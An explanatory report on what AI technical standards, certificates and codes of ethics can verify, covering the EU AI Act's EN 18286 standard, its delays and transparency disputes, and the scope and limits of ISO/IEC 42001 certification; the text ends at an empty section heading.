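# AI standards, certification and codes of ethics: what they can verify and where voluntary codes fall short

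## Standards, certificates and codes, and who checks them

Makers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can use technical standards, certificates and codes of ethics to give outsiders reason to trust their products without a regulator inspecting each one. All three are older than AI, and factories, hospitals, accountants and food producers have used them for decades. The AI industry has inherited their vocabulary, many of their institutions and some of their known weaknesses.

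A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods, usually written by committees at a standards body. For example, an international standard sets the size of A4 paper at 210 by 297 millimetres, so one company's paper fits another company's printer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes that standard and thousands more. It develops standards for computing, including AI, jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO cannot force anyone to comply, so a firm that cuts its paper to another size may struggle to find customers but will not be fined. A standard gains legal force only when a contract or a law refers to it.

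A certificate is a written statement by an independent body that a product, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. Many companies display one for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. The body that issues the certificate examines the company against requirements that someone else wrote. If the company later falls short, that body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the company may lose customers who insist on one.

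A code of ethics is a statement of principles that a company or a professional body says it or its members will follow. Doctors' codes, for instance, require them to keep patients' secrets. Codes are usually written by members of the group they bind. The consequences of a breach vary widely. A doctor who betrays a confidence can lose the licence to practise, because the law backs medical codes, while a company that abandons a principle on its own website may face only angry staff and bad press.

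The categories overlap. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, has the number and format of a standard but offers only guidance. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2010) pointed out that it contains no requirements against which anyone could audit an organisation. In practice, it therefore works more like a code of ethics.

### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for checking. ISO/IEC (2020) defines it as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. This can be done through testing, inspection or auditing. ISO's examples include a laboratory blood test, which measures particular characteristics by a set procedure, and the regular inspection of a fire extinguisher. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria set in advance, often to assess how an organisation works.

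Any of these can come from one of three parties. In first-party assessment, the maker or owner of a thing checks it. In second-party assessment, someone with an interest in using it does, as when a supermarket sends its own staff to inspect a supplier's kitchen. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the thing. The category depends on who controls the work, so even an outside consultant is doing first-party work when carrying out internal audits on a company's behalf and under its control. A company's own statement that it conforms is called a "declaration", and the term "certification" is reserved for a third party's statement.

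That definition allows the company under examination to choose and pay its examiner, and in commercial certification it normally does both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat this as a serious problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers. They want auditors to disclose financial ties. They also want standard terms of engagement that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

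Brundage and colleagues argue for outside assessors partly because a company racing to release a product is badly placed to judge whether it is ready. Their case also rests on some experience, since government institutes in Britain and the United States tested AI models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But they grant that outsiders working from public information often cannot see enough. Developers have the access but also a conflict of interest, so much of the argument over AI auditing is about how to give independent assessors enough access.

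### The chain of trust

A certificate depends on several organisations, each relying on another's work. For example, a small firm that makes bicycle helmets might want an ISO 9001 certificate.

An ISO committee wrote the requirements, but ISO does not issue certificates. ISO says on its help pages that it has no authority over the companies that do, and that it does not monitor or endorse their work.

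The helmet maker therefore hires a certification body, a company that audits firms against standards. The auditors read the firm's written procedures, interview staff, sample records and compare what they find with the standard's requirements. A reviewer weighs their report, and the certification body decides whether to issue the certificate. Every certificate has a scope, which may cover one plant and leave out another. Afterwards the auditors return for repeat checks, called surveillance, that keep the certificate valid.

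Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is itself competent and impartial. It usually comes from a national body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The accreditation body applies standards written for certifiers, which include rules on conflicts of interest. Under the ISO/IEC (2025) rules for certifiers of AI management systems, a certifier may not advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection".

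Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). ISO advises buyers to check whether a certifier is accredited, but cautions that one without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. Accreditation bodies belong to an international association, which was the IAF until the end of 2025 and is now Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

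The chain ends with whoever relies on the result. A shop that wants to stock the helmets can look up an accredited certificate in a public database. Regulators use standards too. According to the European Commission, a product that complies with certain officially cited standards, known as harmonised standards, counts as meeting European Union law until the authorities show otherwise.

The shop has only indirect assurance about the helmet. The accreditation body has examined the certifier, and the certifier has examined the firm's procedures, but possibly nobody outside the firm has tested a helmet. The certificate may also carry less legal weight than the shop supposes. ISO/IEC note in their vocabulary that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a contractual or other legal guarantee.

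### Products, processes and people

Whether a helmet itself is tested depends on the type of certificate. For a product certificate, a laboratory tests samples of the helmet against criteria such as a limit on the force that reaches the head. A process certificate, of which ISO 9001 is the best-known kind, is based on a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how its product performs. A personal certificate covers an individual's skills and experience, such as a welder's.

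Buyers confuse the first two often enough that the accreditation and standards bodies IAF and ISO issued a joint clarification. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* states that the requirements are for an organisation's quality management system, "not for its products". Certification should give confidence in the firm's ability to produce conforming goods. It does not ensure that every item conforms or mean that the goods are superior. For food safety, IAF and ISO add that a certified producer may still have to recall products. Yet the ISO 9001 document puts its qualifications after an opening sentence that a hurried buyer could easily take for a promise about the goods: a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements".

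The silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) are the standard example of a faulty product with perfect paperwork. European law required a certifier to approve PIP's quality system, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland did so. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants, according to *PIP breast implants* (2023), a press release it issued in its own defence. PIP gave TÜV Rheinland's auditors complete design files, batch records and production instructions, all describing the declared silicone gel, while filling at least some implants with a different one. When the fraud came to light in March 2010, surgeons had been fitting the implants for years. TÜV Rheinland then suspended the certificates and later withdrew them.

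Courts have disagreed about how much the auditors should have seen. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act once evidence suggested that a device might not comply. German courts rejected damages claims in more than 240 decisions. In France, however, DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate more than 13,000 women, because the certifier should have noticed that PIP had bought too little of the authorised gel for the number of implants it made. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe 2024 rulings in which France's highest civil court also accepted that the certifier could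 be liable for failing to make inspections it should have made.

On the French view, then, the evidence was in the purchasing figures and would never have shown up in the design files. PIP is an extreme case, because the company set out to deceive. But an honest firm with good procedures can still ship a bad batch, and its certificate would not show that either.

The same limit applies to AI. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shows that auditors have examined how an organisation deals with the risks of its AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the certificate does not establish whether a given chatbot or hiring tool is safe, legal or fair.

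The distinction also matters for the people and firms who evaluate AI systems for others. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to raise the quality of that work: certifying the individuals, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the government chose to start with individuals and left the other two for later. One drawback of accrediting firms, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW, is that the technical standards an accreditation body would need are still few and limited in scope.

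### Why AI strains the model

Conformity assessment was developed for products such as helmets. Engineers specify the thickness of the shell, a laboratory tests a few samples, and later helmets are nearly identical to the ones tested. AI systems differ in at least three ways. First, developers do not write down most of a modern model's behaviour. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the outputs fit the data and the feedback, so auditors have no full specification to check the model against. Second, the inputs are open-ended. Any test of a chatbot covers only a sample of what people might type, so how much a clean result proves is a statistical question. Third, the system changes after release, as developers update the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings should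 lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act tries to address this problem for high-risk systems by combining an assessment before sale with monitoring afterwards and a separate assessment of any "substantial modification". Drug regulators also approve products whose effects nobody can predict from their design alone, and they rely on trials with samples of patients, but a drug keeps the same composition after its trial.

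### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Instruments as different as a factory certificate and a pledge made at the White House can be compared on four points: what criterion applies, who checks it, what evidence they use, and the consequences of failure.

The criterion may be as exact as a maximum force in a laboratory test or as loose as a promise to act responsibly. ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", in detail or in general terms, which allows for both. Loose criteria are easier to agree on and much harder to fail. It also matters whether the criterion applies to the AI system or only to the organisation behind it.

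The question of who checks covers which of the three parties does the checking, who pays for it, and whether anyone has assessed that party's competence.

Auditors' evidence ranges from documents the company selects, through interviews and tests of the finished product, to direct access to a model's internals and training records. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels on roughly this basis. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company, which is what PIP's auditors missed. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the best practice in AI at the start of 2026 was at the lowest level.

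A company that fails a check may be fined, lose a contract or its certificate, or suffer some embarrassment. It may also face no penalty, particularly where it checks itself and has no duty to publish what it finds.

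## The European standards for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, states what "high-risk" AI systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. EU lawmakers began using this approach in 1985, limiting product laws to "essential requirements" and letting standards bodies fill in the rest. The AI standards were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

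### What the Act requires

Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes that the Act lists, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and parts of policing.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life (Article 9). The training and test data must suit the system's purpose, and the provider must check them for biases that could lead to discrimination (Article 10). It must keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12), give users clear instructions (Article 13) and design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14). Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness (coping with errors and unexpected inputs) and cybersecurity.

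Article 17 concerns the company rather than the system. It requires a provider to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing and testing its products, handling data, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration that it conforms. A company selling facial recognition or other biometric systems may need an outside assessor, but it can choose to check its own system if it has followed harmonised standards. Regulated products go through their own sector's procedure, and some sectors offer manufacturers a similar choice. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk rules, confirms that manufacturers keep that choice when they add high-risk AI to a product. Harmonised standards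 can therefore determine whether an independent assessor checks a system. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### How EN 18286 became a standard

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. It was the first standard requested by the Commission to gain legal effect under the Act, almost three and a half years after the request.

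In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked two private organisations to write standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. The two are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, and their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a version that matched the final law.

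A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who divide into working groups. The convenor of the group responsible for EN 18286 comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms. Seven European Commission officials observe the committee without a vote. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that these officials explain the law to the experts and try to catch problems early, but do not write the standards.

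The committee could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, unchanged. The Commission had found that the standard's concept of risk and its aims differed from those of Article 17.

Anyone may comment on a finished draft through a national standards body during a public enquiry, after which the national bodies normally vote. DIN (2026) published the German version of the draft standard on quality management systems on 20 February 2026, sold copies from €149.80 and took comments until 20 April. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies could then buy and follow it, but doing so did not yet give them a legal advantage.

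For that, the Commission has to review the text, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the checklist, a standard should fit EU law without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that compliance can be verified objectively. The checklist also favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources. A quality-management standard cannot meet that preference very well, because Article 17 is itself about the company.

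The Commission's decision citing EN 18286:2026 took effect on 14 October 2026 and created a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat a provider that follows the standard as meeting the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A provider may choose another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a standard falls short, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

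### The missed deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and then a second one in August. Starting early may have contributed to the delay, because the experts began writing standards for a law whose wording was still changing. The drafts were also far from ready. By February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all of them and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover.

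In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an "exceptional package of measures" meant to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive those drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

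CEN and CENELEC pointed out that the enquiry would remain open to everyone and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. But when the formal vote is skipped, the committee defers comments to the next version of the standard. A consumer group could object to a weak requirement and still see it published unchanged, and companies could be following it for some time before a revision appears. Leaving the final drafting to a few people also favours those who could already afford to attend regularly.

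Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for the moment, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

Instead, the EU postponed the rules. Those for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

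According to the amending law, the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems, so the standards were only part of the reason for the postponement. CEN and CENELEC have no formal say over when an EU law applies, but their slow progress helped push the date back by more than a year.

The same law gives the standards bodies more work. A manufacturer of an AI-based medical device has to comply with both the AI Act and medical-device law. The European Parliament and the Council want the Commission to request standards that help such companies meet both sets of rules without duplicate tests and paperwork. Those standards are supposed to build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which did not yet exist when the law passed.

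### Why quality management came first

EN 18286 was the first standard cited in the Official Journal, so in mid-October 2026 no cited standard covered Articles 9 to 15. Providers had no standard with legal effect to follow on risk management, data and bias, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The standard on conformity assessment had not been cited either.

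Quality management was probably the easiest place to start. Companies and auditors have used ISO 9001 for decades, so the committee had a familiar format. Article 17 also lists what a provider's procedures must cover, which gave the committee much of the content. According to a webinar by BSI (2026), the British standards body, which sells standards and related services, neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers everything on that list. Both lack procedures for reporting serious incidents and communicating with the authorities. A committee can fill these gaps by describing what a company must write down and do.

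EN 18286 can also serve every industry because it covers company procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) stresses that the standard is "not specific to any sector". A bank and a maker of medical scanners could hardly share a minimum level of accuracy, but both can appoint someone to report serious incidents, and an auditor can check that each has the procedure and that staff follow it.

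European consumer groups welcomed the result. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work and helped draft the standard, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". The benefit to consumers is less direct than that may sound. PIP's breast implants were unsafe even though the company's quality system had been approved. Article 15 of the AI Act covers whether an AI system makes too many mistakes.

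### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a test

Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, can be misleading when the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a hospital is considering software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, and 20 out of 1,000 patients have the disease. A program that declares everybody healthy is right 980 times, so its accuracy is 98% even though it misses all 20 patients with cancer.

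Now suppose another program finds 18 of the 20 cancers but raises false alarms for 98 of the 980 healthy patients. It is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 90%. Most doctors would prefer it, although its accuracy is lower. A sensible standard would therefore require at least two figures, sensitivity (the share of cancers the program finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Both are 90% for this program.

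The standards committee would then have to decide whether 90% is enough. It might be acceptable if a dermatologist also looks at every photograph, but far too low if the software alone decides who goes home. The Act's word "appropriate" allows either answer, which is reasonable in a law but gives engineers little guidance.

The standards would also have to specify how much testing a provider must do. If a program finds 18 of the 20 cancers in a sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. Narrowing that range to roughly three percentage points either way would take nearly 400 cancers. If 2% of patients have the disease, the provider would need photographs of almost 20,000 people. The choice of patients matters too, because a program that does well on pale skin may miss cancers on dark skin.

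One solution is to standardise the procedure instead of the result. The provider would choose and justify its performance measures, set a minimum acceptable result before testing, use data representative of the patients it expects, and report the uncertainty. An auditor could check each step. But a provider could still pass with a low minimum if it documented its reasons.

The Act requires providers to state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions. It also requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. Neither duty sets a minimum level of accuracy, but a hospital could compare two products if their makers had used the same metrics and similar patients.

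The Commission's checklist makes the task even harder. Under it, the committee should avoid arbitrary choices, which seems to call for a fixed number, but it is also told not to interpret the law, and any number that defines "appropriate" does that. Standards for particular products could set minimums more sensibly, because the people writing them would know what the system is for and what harm its mistakes could do. A general standard for all high-risk AI will probably have to rely more on procedure.

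### Turning a fundamental right into a test

Fundamental rights are even harder, because people can disagree about what to measure even when they have perfect data. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that may lead to unlawful discrimination. Suppose a bank uses AI to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay, and that 40 out of 100 men and 20 out of 100 women in its test groups would default.

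| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 40 | 20 |
| Defaulters the system refuses | 30 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Would repay | 60 | 80 |
| Good borrowers the system refuses | 6 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 6 of 36 (17%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The system catches the same share of defaulters among men and women, and it wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in both groups. But a refused woman is about twice as likely as a refused man to have been a good borrower. The bank could adjust the system to make that figure equal for both groups, but then the error rates in the rows above would differ. As long as the two groups default at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can make all three measures equal.

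European discrimination law does not specify which of the three figures should take priority. A practice that puts women at a disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it, which judges decide on the facts of each case. A standard could require the bank to calculate all three, investigate the gaps and record what it did about them, and an auditor could verify all of this. If the standard also set five percentage points as an acceptable gap, a technical committee would be deciding a question that legislators had left to the courts.

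A committee that sets the required strength of a bolt also makes choices, but few people outside the trade have reason to care who its members are.

### Who writes the rules

In a complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that Big Tech firms had too many seats on JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

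The group had asked the Commission for the affiliations in May. In August, after the complaint, the Commission answered that the responsible department held no document containing them. It later explained to the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. An expert appointed by the Dutch body, for example, might work for a university, a charity or an American software company. The Commission gives these standards their legal force but has no official record of who employs the people writing them.

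In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. If that is right, industry does not have a majority. But the full results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission has no official statistics to check them against. Some of the independents may also have ties to industry, since a self-employed consultant can have large companies as clients. Corporate Europe Observatory demanded that consultants disclose their clients to address this uncertainty.

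Even an accurate head count would not show who has influence, because large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years. The EU helps other groups keep up, with average annual grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants have to cover all their work on standards, not only AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

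The first argument for the existing system is that many of the people who know how to test machine-learning systems work for the companies that build them, and those companies will also have to apply the standards. The Commission rejected using the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude anyone from an AI provider. This is a good argument against banning industry experts, but a weaker one against naming their employers, which would not prevent anyone from taking part.

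CEN and CENELEC also rely on consensus and on the public enquiry, where outsiders can object before a standard is final. They say they have done more to inform the public about AI standards than about other standards, with a dedicated website and a newsletter that ETUC coordinates. However, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential. The committee's code of conduct also asks participants not to reveal the identity or employer of other participants when they use information from outside the official minutes.

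Finally, the defenders point out that the Commission reviews a private committee's text before it has any legal effect. The review can catch a misreading of the Act. But the Commission has less room to object when the committee has chosen one reasonable measure over another, because it says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

### Two judgments and an inquiry

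Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice gave the dispute a legal side. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about crushed rock supplied for an Irish building, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though private organisations write it. One reason was the Commission's control, including "detailed monitoring" of the work. The Commission later tightened its procedures and began publishing citations of standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

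In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free access to harmonised standards, including standards on toy safety. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should be able to read the law. The ruling is awkward for standards bodies, which earn money by selling their documents. By the same reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Commission cited it, so a citizen should now be able to ask the Commission for a copy.

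Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principles of openness should apply while a standard is being written. The Commission disagreed, arguing that a draft has no legal effect, so neither the draft nor the related minutes are part of the law. It also said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Both sides were extending a judgment about finished standards to a question the Court had left open.

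Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of their work was meaningful, and that it was trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

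The Ombudsman cleared the Commission's conduct, which she has the power to examine. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission. A court could still decide that the public has a right to the minutes and the names if someone brought a case. Asking the Commission to reconsider is normally the step before going to court, but Corporate Europe Observatory did not do so after the Commission refused to release the affiliations in August 2025.

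## ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls how it develops, sells or uses AI. ISO and the IEC published it in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size in any industry. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for at least some of their services. India has adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

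### What the standard requires

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the management requirements. A company must decide which of its activities the system covers. Its top managers must issue an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide the necessary resources. The company must then set objectives (measurable if practicable), assess its risks, monitor the results, correct what goes wrong and audit itself at planned intervals. ISO uses the same clause numbers and much of the same wording in its standards for quality and information security, so a company certified to one of those standards can extend its existing procedures.

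For the risk assessment, the company first writes its own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. It identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, estimates how likely they are and how they could affect the company, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. It then chooses measures, which the standard calls controls, to deal with the risks. Managers approve the plan and formally accept the remaining risk.

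The company must also carry out a separate impact assessment of how its system could affect individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. For example, a firm selling software that ranks job applicants might record that older applicants could miss out on interviews. The firm must consider this finding in its risk assessment, but it largely decides for itself whether anyone outside can read the impact assessment.

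Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings. The controls include a way for staff to report concerns, a record of where data came from, event logs while the system is in use, and a plan for telling users about incidents. Most require the company to define or document something. The control on testing, for instance, requires a company to define how it will verify its system and by what criteria, but the standard sets no pass mark. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

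The company picks the controls it needs and checks them against Annex A for any it has overlooked. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for each inclusion or exclusion. A company that only uses a bought-in chatbot could leave out controls on developing a model, and any company can add controls of its own. The standard, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it, also says that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

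### From application to certificate

India's accreditation board, NABCB, vets certifiers with a long checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which sets out the audit rules clause by clause. To see how these rules work, suppose a company has 100 people working on a chatbot that answers the public's questions about medicines.

The company proposes a scope, and the certifier checks that it covers all the significant processes and risks. The certifier then works out how long the audit should last. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba, gives 12 auditor days for a company of this size that produces AI and 8 for one that only uses it. A team of two would need six working days for the longer audit, including time to write the report.

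In the first stage, the auditors read the company's policy, risk assessment and other documents and judge whether the company is ready. The company must tell them in advance if it wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit properly without that material, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access.

The second stage usually includes a visit, although the auditors may do some of the work remotely. They interview staff, watch them work and read records, mainly to find out whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. According to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, a leaflet by a large certification body, its auditors also talk to top managers about the company's strategy and the outcomes they expect. Auditors may do more than this, but the checklist doesn't require them to ask the chatbot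 any questions.

Auditors also cannot read every record. Say the company changed its chatbot 400 times last year and skipped the required safety review 20 times. If the auditors pull 20 change records at random, they have a 35% chance of seeing none of the skipped reviews. NABCB requires certifiers to warn clients about this uncertainty at the closing meeting and to put a disclaimer in the report.

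When auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. For a major one, the certifier must verify that the company has fixed the problem before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, a credible plan to fix it is enough. The auditors may not suggest the solution, since they would later be auditing their own advice. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

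The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once each calendar year to check complaints, changes and earlier problems, but these surveillance audits need not cover the whole system. In the third year they audit the whole system again. If a company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certifier suspends its certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the problem remains after that, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

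A chatbot can change a lot in a year. Clients must report without delay any changes that could affect their management system. The checklist's examples include a new owner, new key staff and major changes to procedures, but not a new version of the model, which could change every answer the chatbot gives.

### What the auditors need to know

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, came out in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports. It adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for bodies that certify management systems.

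Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors must also have completed 24 hours of training and have recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand methods such as machine learning, know the legal duties that apply to AI, and know how to trace a harmful incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Until the end of 2027, team leaders may count three audits of information-security systems in place of three AI audits.

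These requirements should keep out auditors who know nothing about AI. But a privacy specialist with one year of work on AI projects could qualify, and would probably struggle to tell a good test of a large language model from a weak one. A certifier can bring in technical experts to advise the auditors, but the experts may not act as auditors.

Certifiers must also carry insurance or an equivalent. ISO/IEC specify in a note that this covers damage caused by failures to meet the standard's organisational duties, and "is not product liability". A patient harmed by the chatbot would have no obvious claim on it.

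### Reading a certificate

Microsoft keeps its certificate and audit report on a customer portal, and Anthropic's certificate is on its Trust Center. Automation Anywhere, an American company whose software and AI agents do routine office work, publishes its certificate on its website. A-LIGN (2025), the certifier, confirms in the opening sentence that the company "has a Management System according to ISO/IEC 42001". The rest of the scope describes the products that the system supports.

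| Wording of the scope | A customer may infer | A customer may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| "All AI based automation software products, service platforms and solutions" | The company's procedures apply to all the AI it sells | Auditors examined every product |
| "delivered to AAI customers" | The procedures cover the customer's purchase | They also cover the company's own use of AI, for example in hiring |
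| "Custom homegrown models and third party LLMs" | The company has procedures for its own large language models and for those it buys in | Auditors looked at how the suppliers trained their models |
| "AI Agent based automation products" | The same procedures apply to agents | An agent does its job correctly and stays within its permissions |

The certificate also refers to the company's statement of applicability. A careful customer would ask for that document, because it shows which of the 38 controls the company left out and why.

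The certificate lists Bedrock as one of the outside sources of models. Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers, including Anthropic. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page says that Schellman certified Bedrock and that the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman. AWS reported "no findings" from the first yearly check in November 2025. Anthropic also lists a certificate among the credentials for its commercial products. A bank that buys an invoice-paying agent built on Anthropic's model could therefore find three certificates behind it. Three audit teams would have examined the companies' procedures, but none would have had to check whether the agent pays the right invoices.

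The certificates do not transfer to the bank either. AWS tells customers that its certificate does not certify them, although it may make it easier for them to obtain their own. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* likewise makes customers responsible for hiring an assessor to evaluate their own controls and their setup of the product.

Certificates under the same standard can differ greatly in scope. Auditdata, a Danish company, has a certificate for using AI to support software development, consulting and internal work. Someone who saw only "ISO 42001 certified" could easily assume that it covered AI inside the company's products. Microsoft's overview covers two services, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and the company separately announced certification for Microsoft Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models.

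Companies tend to claim more for their certificates than certifiers do. Microsoft tells customers that an independent party has validated its "framework and capabilities to effectively manage risks". Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. EY CertifyPoint (2026) goes further on an ISO 9001 certificate it issued to Google, disclaiming "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" because it examined only samples.

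### How a company can conform while its chatbot does harm

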